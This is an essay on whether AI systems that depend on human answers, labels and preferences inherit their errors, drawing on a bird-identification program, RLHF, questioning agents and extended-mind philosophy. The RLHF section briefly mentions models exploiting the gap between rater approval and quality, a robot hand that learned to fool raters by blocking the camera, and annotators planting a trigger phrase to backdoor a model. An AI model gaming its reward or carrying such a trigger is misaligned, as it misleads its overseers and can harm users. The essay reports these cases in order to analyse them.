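# Whether AI systems that rely on human responses inherit the unreliability of those responses

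## The objection and the systems it concerns

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely partly on input from people. Users answer a program's questions, paid workers label its training data, and people who use chatbots write the messages that the replies are based on. People make mistakes, and a few click at random or lie. This leads to the objection that a system relying on such people can be no more reliable than they are, especially if it takes their input at face value.

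*The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple case, a program that identifies birds by analysing a photograph and then asking its user questions. Most people cannot name an Indigo Bunting, but nearly all can say whether a bird has a blue belly, so such a program can ask them that. If the picture is small and badly lit, the user may wrongly answer no. If the program then rules out every blue-bellied species, it rules out the right one, and no later answer can restore it. Smart's *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* describes the machine as "utterly dependent on the responses of the human participants" for the hardest photographs.

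The user's "no" is a human response, meaning anything a person supplies and a system uses, such as an answer, a label, a rating, a preference or a statement. The person who gives it is the respondent. Human responses and the system's outputs each have an error rate, the share of them that are wrong. The objection is a claim about how the two rates are related.

### Where people come in

Human responses enter a system at three points: while it works on a task, while engineers train it, and while a user talks to it.

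The bird program asks its questions during a task, as do many AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to carry out a job in several steps. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, wrote 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records, such as that vehicle 1 had to be back at the depot by 10:00. When four LLMs received all these facts at the outset, 5 to 28 percent of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When the same models had to ask for the facts, 58 to 98 percent were. The researchers attributed most of the loss to questions that the models failed to ask, so the gap shows how much the plans depend on facts from people, not how often people get those facts wrong. In *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes details from long tasks, agents recovered some of their lost performance when they could question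 a user. That user was another language model that had the missing text, which made it a nearly ideal respondent.

Some systems rely on human responses earlier, during training, and the effects last longer. Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, gives the example of Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted telescope images of galaxies by shape. Other researchers then trained neural networks on the volunteers' labels to classify galaxies automatically. A wrong label can slightly affect everything the trained network does afterwards, whereas a wrong answer to the bird program spoils only one identification. People can also supply responses without knowing it. Smart points out that Google's ranking of web pages draws on the links people make, and Amazon's recommendations draw on what they buy.

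In conversation, users can volunteer information without being asked. A user might mention that she is allergic to nuts, that her landlord kept the deposit, or that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot must reply with those statements in its input. It could check the statement about Sydney but has no way to check the one about the landlord. For most of what people say about their own lives, the user is the only source.

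### How preferences train a chatbot

How a chatbot treats such statements depends partly on its training, and much of that training has used human judgements of a particular kind. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called the central method for refining the leading LLMs of the time. In its usual form it goes like this:

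1. The model writes two outputs for the same prompt, say two explanations of why a tomato plant has yellow leaves.
2. A person picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on a large number of these labels. It learns to give each output a score that predicts how highly people would rate it.
4. The engineers then adjust the original model so that it writes outputs with high scores.

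The third step has a standard formula. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, set it out as follows, with r(A) for the score of output A:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice. Suppose A is better and leads by 2. The penalty is then about 0.13 if the label is correct and about 2.13 if the label swaps the two outputs. Training on the swapped label shrinks A's lead, which makes the scores less accurate, although one bad label among thousands changes them very little.

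In the fourth step, the reward model scores each new output in place of people. The engineers train the system to maximise these scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A variant called direct preference optimisation trains the system directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Casper and colleagues stress that the labels record what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and that a system can score well by exploiting the difference.

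### The argument

Stated premise by premise, the objection runs:

1. The system's outputs depend on human responses.
2. Some human responses are false or nonsense.
3. The system accepts the responses as given.
4. So the outputs are as unreliable as the responses.

The first premise is true of all the systems above, though to different degrees. The bird program identifies some easy photographs without asking anyone. An agent that has to learn when a vehicle is due back can get that information only from people.

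Nobody is likely to deny that human responses are unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and others in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared real users of AI agents with simulated ones, found that users were the main source of failure in 62.2 percent of the failed conversations with real people. Although this figure doesn't measure how often users' responses are wrong, it suggests that users are not dependable.

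Systems differ most in how far they satisfy premise 3. Branson and colleagues' program does not have to treat a "no" as final, because it includes a model of how users tend to answer. Standard RLHF is an intermediate case. Its formula allows for people choosing the lower-scoring output some of the time, so no single label counts as certain, but it does not identify which labels are suspect. The argument needs this premise because a system that detected and discarded every false response would satisfy the first two premises and still pass on no errors.

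Even with premise 3, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise linking the reliability of single responses to the reliability of an output, which may draw on one response or a million. The argument relies on the simplest such premise without stating it, namely that each output depends on one response and is wrong exactly when that response is wrong.

### What it means to inherit errors

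Inheritance is the passing of errors in human responses into a system's outputs. For a system that makes no errors of its own, comparing the two error rates settles how much of it there is. Inheritance is partial if the output error rate is lower than the response error rate, full if the two are equal, and amplified if the output error rate is higher. (Zero output errors would mean no inheritance.)

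Take three programs that receive answers to yes-or-no questions. One answer in ten is wrong, and the errors are independent of each other.

| How the program uses the answers | Output error rate | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a single answer | 10% | full |
| Needs eight answers, all of them right | 57% | amplified |
| Takes the majority of three answers to one question | 2.8% | partial |

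The eight-question program is a version of the bird program that accepts every answer it gets, since eight yes-or-no questions are about enough to single out one species among 200. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the program has a 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%, chance of at least one wrong answer, which is enough to make it fail. The three-answer vote fails only if two or three answers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The respondents are equally fallible in all three cases, and none of the programs checks an answer against the facts.

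So premises 1 to 3 can all be true whether the output error rate is higher or lower than the response error rate. A looser version of the objection says that a system can be *no more* reliable than its respondents. The eight-question program is consistent with this version because it does far worse than its user, but the vote is a counterexample because it is more reliable than its respondents.

A strict reader might reply that voting is a form of scrutiny, because it overrules the dissenting response, and that premise 3 therefore fails. An example from planning avoids this objection. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, and the researchers included this fact because the same plan is best whether or not it is true. A planner that picks that plan can accept a false report about vehicle 2 without checking it, and the plan will be no worse.

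Real systems make errors of their own, and when they do, the bare comparison misleads. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for simulated users who were awkward to deal with but kept to the goal and facts of the task. These users lowered the agents' scores in all 28 combinations of agent and subject area, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. Yet where the researchers audited the failed runs, at most 2.5 percent contained a mistake by the simulated user serious enough to spoil the task, so false responses caused hardly any of the drop.

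The remedy is to compare the system's error rate with the rate it would have if every human response were correct. If it errs on 10 percent of outputs but would err on 4 percent with correct responses, the inherited error is 6 percentage points. This difference should then be compared with the error rate of the responses themselves.

### Ways for a response to be bad

"False or nonsense" lumps together responses that go wrong for quite different reasons.

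People sometimes make honest mistakes, as when a birdwatcher misjudges a colour in evening light. They may also give nonsense responses, which do not depend on the truth, as when a bored annotator always clicks the left-hand output without reading either one. Casper and colleagues note that annotators are often paid per example, which rewards working quickly rather than carefully.

A systematic error is one that many respondents make in the same direction. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of grasping it, because the two looked alike on the screen. The raters could all have been careful and sincere, and adding another rater who saw the same images would not have helped.

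A respondent who lies knows that the answer is false. For example, a man who is embarrassed about one of his medicines tells a pharmacy's chatbot that he takes no others. A strategic answer is meant to produce a result, as when a restaurant owner gives a rival one star to lower its average rating. Adversarial responses are chosen to push a system towards an outcome the respondent wants. Some lies are adversarial, but the embarrassed man's is not, because he only wants to keep a secret. Casper and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an annotator could prefer harmful outputs whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the phrase triggers harmful behaviour in the finished model. They thought it unclear how feasible this was.

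Whether respondents lied or made honest mistakes is a poor guide to how their errors will affect the combined result. Honest mistakes can be random, meaning they have no consistent direction and are independent between respondents, or they can all lean the same way, as they did among the robot's raters. Lies can also lean the same way if enough people are embarrassed about the same thing. A majority vote works well when errors are independent and badly when they are shared.

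A reply can also be defective without being "false or nonsense" if it leaves out a fact the system needs. In Tang and colleagues' sessions with 19 human participants, 43 percent of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of the replies from a default simulated user.

### Reports and wishes

"The belly is blue" is a factual claim that can be checked against the bird, whereas "Find me the shortest route" expresses a wish and gives an instruction, so it can't be wrong in the same way. One conversation can easily contain both. Of the hidden items in Tang and colleagues' tasks, 48 percent changed a number in the records, while 9 percent changed the plan's goal.

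A user's wish can still mislead a system. She may misstate it by pressing the wrong button, which gives the system the wrong instruction. Or she may state it correctly but hold it for a bad reason. For example, a traveller may insist on the coastal train because she wrongly believes it is faster. The system then has the right instruction but will plan a journey she would not have chosen had she seen the timetable. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the system's job is to do what she says or to get her there sooner.

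Preference labels can express factual judgments or tastes. An annotator who prefers an explanation that names the wrong cause of a tomato plant's yellow leaves has made a factual mistake, but annotators who disagree over which of two accurate explanations is better because one is shorter are expressing different tastes, and neither is wrong. Casper and colleagues' simple formal account of RLHF assumes a single human whose desires fit one consistent reward function. When many annotators want different things, opposite labels on the same pair can both be sincere and correct, and nobody can compute an error rate until somebody decides whose preference the system should follow.

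## What automatic endorsement means

The objection's third premise is automatic endorsement, meaning that the system treats human responses as true, or as correct guidance, without scrutiny. The phrase comes from the philosophy of mind, where *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) applied it to a man reading his own notebook. Clark and Chalmers thought that whether something outside a person's head counts as part of that person's mind depends partly on how far the person trusts it.

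### Otto's notebook

Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks in the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. It seems clear that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as a stored memory guides hers. They relied on a general rule, now known as the parity principle, that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head counts as thinking wherever it happens.

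They also imagined a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street and inherits the notebook's error in full, because he does nothing between reading the entry and acting on it that could catch it.

Not every written record works like this. Someone who consults a guidebook once doesn't thereby believe everything in it. Clark and Chalmers listed four features that made Otto's case a clear one:

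1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses whatever he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure about the fourth feature, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or through tampering with memory. But it matters a great deal for a system that relies on people. Otto doesn't question an entry when he reads it, but he could have questioned it when he wrote it, so he is trusting his own earlier judgement. When a user tells the bird program that the bird's belly is not blue, the program has no earlier judgement to rely on. If it accepts the answer at once, nobody but the user has considered whether the answer is true.

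For Otto, to endorse an entry is to believe it. In the comments on Kenneth Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers explained that "endorse" meant roughly having the belief consciously in mind. Whether a program believes anything is a harder question, but the equivalent would be using the answer in later steps exactly as it would use an established fact. A bird program endorses a "no" in this sense if it then rules out every blue-bellied species, but not if it only lowers the odds of those species.

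### Why a human respondent is a hard case

Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could serve the same role as the notebook. One partner in an unusually interdependent couple might store some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about which meals she likes. This would require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, which they thought most relationships might lack or have only on particular subjects.

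*Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, set out three conditions and dropped the one about past endorsement. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, and its information must be easy to access when needed. The information must also be "more-or-less automatically endorsed". He took this to mean that the person trusts it about as much as a clear memory and does not usually scrutinize it critically, "unlike the opinions of other people". By this standard, Google on a phone did not qualify, and other people could only in rare cases.

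Clark used other people's opinions as his example of something we normally scrutinise. If a system weighed its users' answers in the same way before accepting them, premise 3 would be false of it. If it treats them as Otto treats his notebook, it gives a stranger the trust that Clark reserved for something very like one's own memory.

Stored responses complicate this a little. Suppose a chatbot records that a user is allergic to nuts and rereads the note months later. This resembles Otto consulting his notebook, because the chatbot is consulting its own record. But the record came from the user, and rereading it adds no evidence that the user was right. If the chatbot first accepted the statement without scrutiny, the note is no more reliable than the user was.

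### People as parts of a machine

In all these examples, tools extend a person's cognition. Smart reverses these roles in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* (2018), arguing that the physical parts that carry out a machine's cognitive processes may sometimes include people.

Smart argues for this by substitution. In his example, a computer hands one of its subroutines to a person, who takes exactly as long as the usual circuits and produces the same outputs. If the computer had used a backup processor instead, we would call the processor part of the system. The person does the same job, so Smart sees no reason to describe the person differently. He argues similarly that if software took over the sorting done by Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, everyone would regard the software as part of what classifies the galaxies, so the volunteers must have been part of it before.

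Smart proposes three criteria for a case of this kind:

1. We are prepared to call the process cognitive.
2. Human and technical elements carry it out together.
3. The technical elements are the main source of control and coordination.

The third criterion is meant to exclude someone who simply uses a computer to help her think. Smart considers it perhaps the most troublesome of the three, but he thinks the bird program meets it. The program decides whether to consult anyone, which question to ask and when to ask it, given what it has already worked out. For example, it need not ask about the shape of a beak if it can infer it.

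Philosophers who accept all this for people may still doubt that it applies to machines. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a chatbot they built called Digital Andy, which retrieves passages of Clark's publications from an external database before it answers. They concluded that the database did not make it an extended system, but left the question open for future systems. The objection about unreliable respondents applies either way, because a user's wrong "no" can keep a program from identifying a bird correctly whether the user is part of the program or only its informant.

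Smart's thesis separates depending on people from trusting them. Endorsement is not among his three criteria, so a machine can meet all three and still check people's answers or give them less weight than established facts. For example, he imagines a system for mapping craters on Mars that shows volunteers about five images a second and records the electrical activity of their brains, which changes when a crater appears. Although the volunteers could hardly be more like components, the machine does not take their signals at face value, but tries to reconcile each person's signals with other people's and with its own analysis of the images.

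In ordinary engineering, a system can check one of its own parts for errors. Some computer memory, for example, stores extra bits so that the computer can detect and correct errors in the stored data, and the memory is still considered part of the computer.

Clark held that if Otto grew suspicious and began checking his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. This need not conflict with Smart's view, because Clark was asking what Otto believes, while Smart was asking which components carry out a process. A notebook that Otto distrusts is a poor guide to his beliefs, though he may still use it as evidence. A machine can likewise use a person's answer as evidence without adopting it.

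### Memory that checks itself

Clark's standard for endorsement was clear recall from biological memory, so it matters how far people endorse what they recall. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, drew on psychological research to argue that ordinary memory lacks three of the four features that Clark and Chalmers listed. Much of what it stores is inaccessible at any given moment. It keeps information because the information is relevant, whether or not the person ever believed it. And people do not automatically endorse what they recall, because processes that psychologists call metamemory first help determine whether they accept it.

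These processes use cues such as how easily the memory came to mind and what its source probably is. People judge the source partly from how detailed the memory is. Someone who remembers locking the front door this morning may notice that the memory lacks detail, suspect that it is from yesterday, and go back to check.

Michaelian therefore tried replacing automatic endorsement with weaker conditions, requiring only that the agent decide whether to accept or reject what it retrieves and trust at least some of it. Otto still qualifies, since he considers his entries trustworthy and accepts them all. Michaelian thought even these conditions were incomplete, because biological memory rebuilds its contents while a notebook preserves them. He concluded that external memory is not really memory, but he did not think this refuted the claim that minds can extend beyond the head.

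Aizawa uses two examples to argue that a person can have a memory without trusting it. Dotto always recalls the right name when he sees a face but never relies on the names he recalls. Doubting Dan scores exactly as well as Dan on memory tests for nonsense syllables but is convinced that he gets every answer wrong. It would be odd to say that either man lacks the memories he distrusts.

Chalmers replied that he and Clark had never offered the four features as necessary conditions. The features made Otto's case clear, and similar cases that lacked them would be less clear. He compared them to the features that make Monopoly a game, since ring-a-roses may lack all of those and still be a game for other reasons. Another commenter, Daniel Weiskopf, suggested that Dotto remembers the name but does not *believe* it, so that endorsement is a mark of belief and not of memory in general. Michaelian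 accepted that Clark and Chalmers had offered no definition of memory, but answered that their argument still worked only if the features were central to memory, because the notebook was supposed to qualify by having them.

Chalmers's reply answers the cases of Dotto and Dan, which are counterexamples only to the claim that automatic endorsement is necessary. But if it is not necessary even for humans, the fact that a system relies on its users' answers as Otto relies on his notebook does not show that it endorses them. Premise 3 therefore has to be shown separately for each system, by looking at how it handles the answers.

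Michaelian's evidence also shows that "automatic" is ambiguous. It can mean without deliberate thought or without any check at all. Much of metamemory is automatic in the first sense but is still a check. Clark addressed a related problem in *What "extended me" knows* (2015): the more a device seems to be part of someone's mind, the less it seems like something that person could skilfully assess. His solution was "epistemic hygiene" that happens below the level of the whole person, without conscious attention. Similarly, a program with a built-in error model that discounts every user's answer by a fixed amount doesn't assess answers individually, but it doesn't accept them as given either. Premise 3 requires "automatic" in the second sense.

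### Information that other people can tamper with

Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, raised a different difficulty, which Clark discusses at length. Signals inside the body pass between parts that evolved to cooperate. But notebooks, maps and other people belong to a shared world where some agents gain by misleading others, so creatures that take in information from it need defences. A cat crossing a lawn, for example, stops and looks hard even when the way seems clear. Parsell (2005) used this point against Clark's second condition, arguing that if people must guard against deceit when they retrieve information from outside, we should not expect them to endorse it automatically.

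Clark agreed about the danger but denied that we are always on guard. In experiments on "change blindness", viewers of a short film often miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else. Clark argued that the brain relies on the visible world as a stable store without checking it, because such tampering is rare. He held that the less guarded a person is against a source, the more the source resembles an internal one.

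Sterelny could answer that what matters is how easily others can deceive us, whatever precautions we take. Clark anticipated this. He pointed out that an alien able to interfere with the energy passing between someone's synapses could corrupt her biological memory too, so vulnerability alone cannot separate the mind from the world. He thought what mattered was the level of vulnerability normal for a creature's surroundings, and that the creature's habits of checking were a fairly good guide to that level. If Otto doesn't worry about forged entries in his notebook, it may be as secure as it needs to be.

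This may well save the extended mind, but it offers little reassurance about a system that depends on people. On Clark's account, a source resembles part of the mind because its user has low defences against it, and low defences also help liars. A chatbot that checked nothing its users told it would be treating them much as Otto treats his notebook, and would be very easy to fool. We also can't assume that a system's checks suit the risk of deception it faces. Few people have any reason to forge an entry in Otto's notebook, whereas a public website takes answers from anyone who visits and checks only what its designers thought to check. In a later paper, Sterelny came to a fairly mild conclusion, calling the extended mind picture "not false" and treating its cases as the extreme end of a much wider practice of using the environment to support thought.

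### Trust that has to be earned

Even a source that nobody tampers with may be unreliable, and a person who trusts it blindly may be right only by luck. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, discuss Keith Lehrer's example of TrueTemp, a man who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and who has no idea that it is there. The device is always available and he accepts everything it delivers, so he satisfies Clark's three conditions. Most philosophers nevertheless deny that he *knows* the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup argue that he lacks knowledge because he has never recognised the device as reliable.

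They therefore added a fourth condition. According to the review of the volume in NDPR (2018), an online journal of philosophy book reviews, it requires that the resource's reliability "be reliably and non-circularly endorsed". Otto cannot meet this condition, because using the notebook to confirm its own accuracy is circular and his memory is too poor to provide a check. The reviewer was not much troubled by this, arguing that most theories of knowledge run into circularity somewhere. That is a fair defence of Otto, who is then no worse off than the rest of us when we use memory to check memory.

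Machines can sometimes test a person's reliability in a way Otto cannot. A bird program can show a user photographs of birds it has already identified and check how often she describes them correctly. This is not circular as long as the identifications came from another source. Asking her whether she is usually right would not help. A chatbot is in Otto's position when a tenant tells it about her lost deposit, because it has no such test.

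Perhaps we should not require explicit endorsement of a source. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, consider people who use AI tools so fluently that they stop noticing them. Critics worry that such users absorb the tools' mistakes. Naeem and Hauser reply that people are unlikely to use a tool this way if they find it unreliable. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names objects for blind users. An early version fails to mention closed doors, so its owners keep walking into them. Many go on using their canes, and one owner, Amna, returns the device because it needs her constant attention. In a variant of the example, she keeps it and learns to believe what it says but to conclude nothing when it is silent. Her way of using the device is then reliable even though the device is still faulty.

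They also think that a user can rely on a tool seamlessly and still be alert to its errors. A user who knows there is a table in her kitchen will notice if EarSpeak omits it while she is standing there. She doesn't need to reflect on the device beforehand, because the error conflicts with something else she believes. She can therefore avoid Carter and Kallestrup's circle, since she can be sensitive to a tool's failures without first proving that it works. Record and Miller, whose work the NDPR review describes, go further in their study of drivers who navigate by phone. They argue that people who use such technology often have a responsibility to check it, especially when the stakes are high, and that automatic trust should not be a condition of extension.

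Naeem and Hauser argue from what people would plausibly do with an invented device, EarSpeak, and they acknowledge where the argument fails. If EarSpeak missed one table in a hundred, or called tables desks, its user might never find a pattern in the mistakes. Someone who knows that the deep sea is dark will reject a chatbot's claim that creatures there live directly off sunlight, but may well accept its claim that they eat certain rocks.

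The argument is weaker still when a machine relies on a person. Amna loses confidence in EarSpeak because she walks into doors. A bird program that receives a wrong answer and names the wrong species gets no comparable signal, unless the answer conflicts with its own analysis of the photograph or someone later tells it which bird was there. Even then, it will treat the next answer differently only if its designers have given it a way to learn from the mistake.

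## How much one fallible answer is worth

If the bird program treats a user's answer as evidence rather than as fact, it should adjust its probabilities based on how often people give that answer for each species.

### Updating on a yes

Suppose the program has narrowed a photograph down to two equally likely species, an Indigo Bunting and a finch with no blue on its belly. It asks the user whether the belly is blue, and the user says yes. Past users said yes for 90 percent of buntings and, because of shadows and haste, for 20 percent of finches.

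Bayes' rule gives the probability of each species after the answer:

P(bunting | yes) = P(yes | bunting) × P(bunting) / P(yes)

P(finch | yes) = P(yes | finch) × P(finch) / P(yes)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(yes) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(bunting | yes) / P(finch | yes) = [P(bunting) / P(finch)] × [P(yes | bunting) / P(yes | finch)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the only way the answer affects the odds. Here it is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The odds go from even to 4.5 to 1, so the bunting's probability is 4.5 / 5.5, or 0.82. An answer of "no" would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.8, or 1/8, lowering the bunting's probability to 0.11.

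A program that accepts the yes as true sets the bunting's probability to 1 and the finch's to 0. Suppose the bird was actually a finch, and the user next says that its breast is streaked, which people say for 80 percent of finches and 10 percent of buntings. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 4.5 to 1 for the bunting by 1/8, which gives 0.56 to 1, so the finch becomes likelier. The program that accepted the yes cannot make this correction, because multiplying the finch's odds of 0 by 8 leaves them at 0.

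If both programs had to stop after the first answer, Bayes' rule would not improve accuracy. Both would name the bunting after a yes and the finch after a no, so both would be right 85 percent of the time and inherit the user's errors in full. The Bayesian program's advantage is that after a yes it still gives the finch an 18 percent chance, so there is reason to ask another question, and the program can use the reply.

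### Nonsense and lies

Someone who clicks without looking at the photograph is as likely to click yes for a finch as for a bunting, so her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. This holds whether she picks at random or always clicks yes.

Random answers are harmless only if the program can detect them. Otherwise, it multiplies the odds by 4.5 on no evidence. It can rarely identify a particular user who is clicking at random, but it may have an estimate of how common such users are. Suppose 30 percent of users click at random, choosing yes half the time, and the original figures hold for everyone else. Then people say yes for 78 percent of buntings and 29 percent of finches. The likelihood ratio for any user's yes, including a careful user's, falls to 2.7, and a yes raises the bunting's probability to only 0.73.

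A consistent liar, on the other hand, is as informative as an honest person if her lying is known. If she always says the opposite of what she sees, she says yes for 10 percent of buntings and 80 percent of finches. Her no has the likelihood ratio of 4.5 that an honest yes would have, so the program can reverse her answers. If she lies exactly half the time, she says yes for half the buntings and half the finches, and her answers are worthless. Liars are hard to use because how often they lie is seldom known.

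### Information per answer

Information theory measures the value of an answer in bits, where one bit is what a perfectly reliable answer provides when yes and no are equally likely. If the user's answer is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is true, it provides

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Before the user replies, her answer is a toss-up, which is one bit of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty is about her and not the bird, since even someone who knew the species could not be sure what she would say. H(e) is the uncertainty that person would still have, so the formula subtracts it from the one bit. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use the general form of this subtraction to choose questions for a language model to ask.

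Identifying one species among 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. Dividing this by the bits each answer provides gives a rough minimum for the number of questions.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Minimum number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 15 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 28 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 65 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 80%, and the program knows it | 0.28 | 28 |

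A real program will need more answers than this because few questions split the remaining species evenly. It will also never be completely certain. But as long as it has new questions to ask and the errors are independent, a user who is wrong a fifth of the time slows identification without limiting how accurate it can become.

### How the bird program applies this

Branson and colleagues built their program around the same calculation, with 200 species in place of two.

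The system starts with computer vision software that looks for 15 parts of the bird, such as the beak and belly, compares what it finds with each species, and turns the resulting scores into prior probabilities. In the 2014 version, the software's first choice was right for about 56 percent of photographs.

The error model came from the answers that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, gave to 312 yes-or-no questions about 11,788 photographs. The researchers used the training photographs to estimate how often people say yes to each question for each species. They kept the species separate because people disagree about colours as well as misjudging them. If half of all users call a certain sparrow brown and the other half call it buff, the program treats both answers as equally likely, without having to determine which is right.

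A few dozen answers might not include a single yes, and an estimate of zero would bring back the problem with automatic endorsement. The researchers avoided this by adding four imaginary answers to each count, split between yes and no in the same proportions as the answers for all species together. Suppose 29 workers all say that a finch's belly is not blue, while 5 percent of answers across all species are yes. The estimated chance of a yes is then (4 × 0.05 + 0) / (4 + 29), or about 0.6 percent. If a user then says yes, the finch becomes very unlikely, but later answers can still raise its probability.

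For each possible question, the program calculates how likely each answer is, how that answer would change the species probabilities, and how much uncertainty would remain. It then chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, which favours questions that people answer reliably and that divide the remaining species roughly in half. The 2014 version also divides the expected reduction by the time people usually take to answer, because clicking on a beak is quicker than choosing a colour from a list. After each reply, the program multiplies each species' probability by the stored rate for that answer, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and chooses the next question.

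### Perfect users and real ones

The first version, from 2010, already got most of its accuracy from people who could not have named the birds. *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a set of lecture slides by Hays, reports that it identified 19 percent of birds with vision alone, 66 percent with users' answers alone and 69 percent with both. Vision helped more with speed, cutting the average number of questions from 11.1 to 6.4.

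In 2014, Branson and colleagues tested a version of the program that assumed every answer was correct. They switched off the computer vision and used only yes-or-no questions. When simulated users always gave the answers listed for the species, accuracy reached 100 percent within eight questions, consistent with the table above. With the workers' real answers, accuracy levelled off at around 20 percent, because a single inconsistent answer reduced the right species' probability to zero. When the program used the measured error model instead, accuracy on the same kind of answers kept rising as it asked more questions.

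This is close to a direct test of how much premise 3 matters. The respondents were equally unreliable under both treatments, but the program used their answers differently. If each identification took eight independent answers, a success rate of 20 percent would correspond to an error rate of about 18 percent per answer. That estimate is rough, and many of these "errors" were probably disagreements about what to call a colour.

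The program took an average of 20.5 seconds of a user's time per bird with all its features on, compared with 76.7 seconds without computer vision. These times come from simulations that replayed the workers' recorded answers. The simulations assumed that a user recognises the right species as soon as it reaches the top of the list and never accepts a wrong one.

A study with 27 live users showed how much that last assumption matters. Each person identified ten birds, when the vision software was right only about 30 percent of the time. The 20 users who were new to both birdwatching and the program were right 54 percent of the time and took an average of 73.7 seconds per bird. Three expert birdwatchers were right 93 percent of the time, but experts had scored about the same in a small earlier test of how well they knew the species, so we can learn little about the program from their result.

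Branson and colleagues thought the novices fell short mainly because of the last step. The program displayed its ten most likely species, and the user could open a gallery of example photographs and choose one. Someone who knows nothing about sparrows will easily choose the wrong one. The program weighed all the earlier answers against its error model but automatically accepted this choice as final, even though novices were least reliable at this step.

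Five users also tried an existing online field guide. They took 219 seconds per bird, and their identifications were further from the right species. The researchers attributed their program's advantage to its tolerance of wrong answers and its use of computer vision, but the comparison was too small to separate the effects of the two.

### Agents that question their users

Today's agents ask questions in ordinary language, and nobody can collect thousands of answers to every possible question in advance. *BED-LLM* and *Value of Information* (2026) replace measured error rates with a language model's predictions of how someone would answer if each possibility were true.

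Choudhury and colleagues tested this on the game Twenty Questions. An earlier method assumes that the correct candidate determines the answer to each question, so it looks for questions that split the candidates evenly. That standard may favor "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?", even though someone who knew which celebrity it was might have to guess. Allowing for such guesses raised GPT-4o's success rate from 63 to 86 percent on celebrities and from 83 to 93 percent on animals. Another language model, not a person, gave the answers. The new method still discards any candidate that makes an earlier answer too improbable, so one sufficiently surprising mistake could eliminate the right one.

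An agent may also be able to check what it has heard. Xie and colleagues list a distinct type of error in which an agent accepts a user's description of a device although it has a diagnostic tool that could test it. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, calculate whether a simulated household robot should accept a person's claim, reject it, ask about it or check it. In one example, a person says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2, and the robot gives this a 50% chance of being true. A wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, so accepting or rejecting the claim has an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty for asking the person to clarify is 0.25 if her reply is sure to be right, and the penalty for looking in the cabinet is 0.10. The robot looks, finds a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

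By the same calculation, if the person always replies but is right only 80 percent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 0.25 + 0.20, or 0.45, which is slightly better than guessing. At 70 percent accuracy it is 0.55, so the robot should not ask.

Cheng and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to ask a person allows for mistaken replies, but it assumes that the robot will then follow any clear reply. This can go wrong when the robot already has good evidence. Suppose its evidence makes it 90 percent likely that the saltshaker is in the cabinet, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time says that it isn't. The reply lowers that probability only to about 69 percent, so a robot that follows the reply will usually be wrong.

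The experiments, in which all the speakers were simulated, gave only weak evidence that adjusting for the speaker's reliability helped. Starting with better probabilities, based on counts of where objects had usually been in the robot's training households, helped more clearly. The robot then needed less checking and asking, and the reduction appeared again in a second set of 308 scenarios. It made four wrong decisions in each set, for an accuracy of nearly 99 percent.

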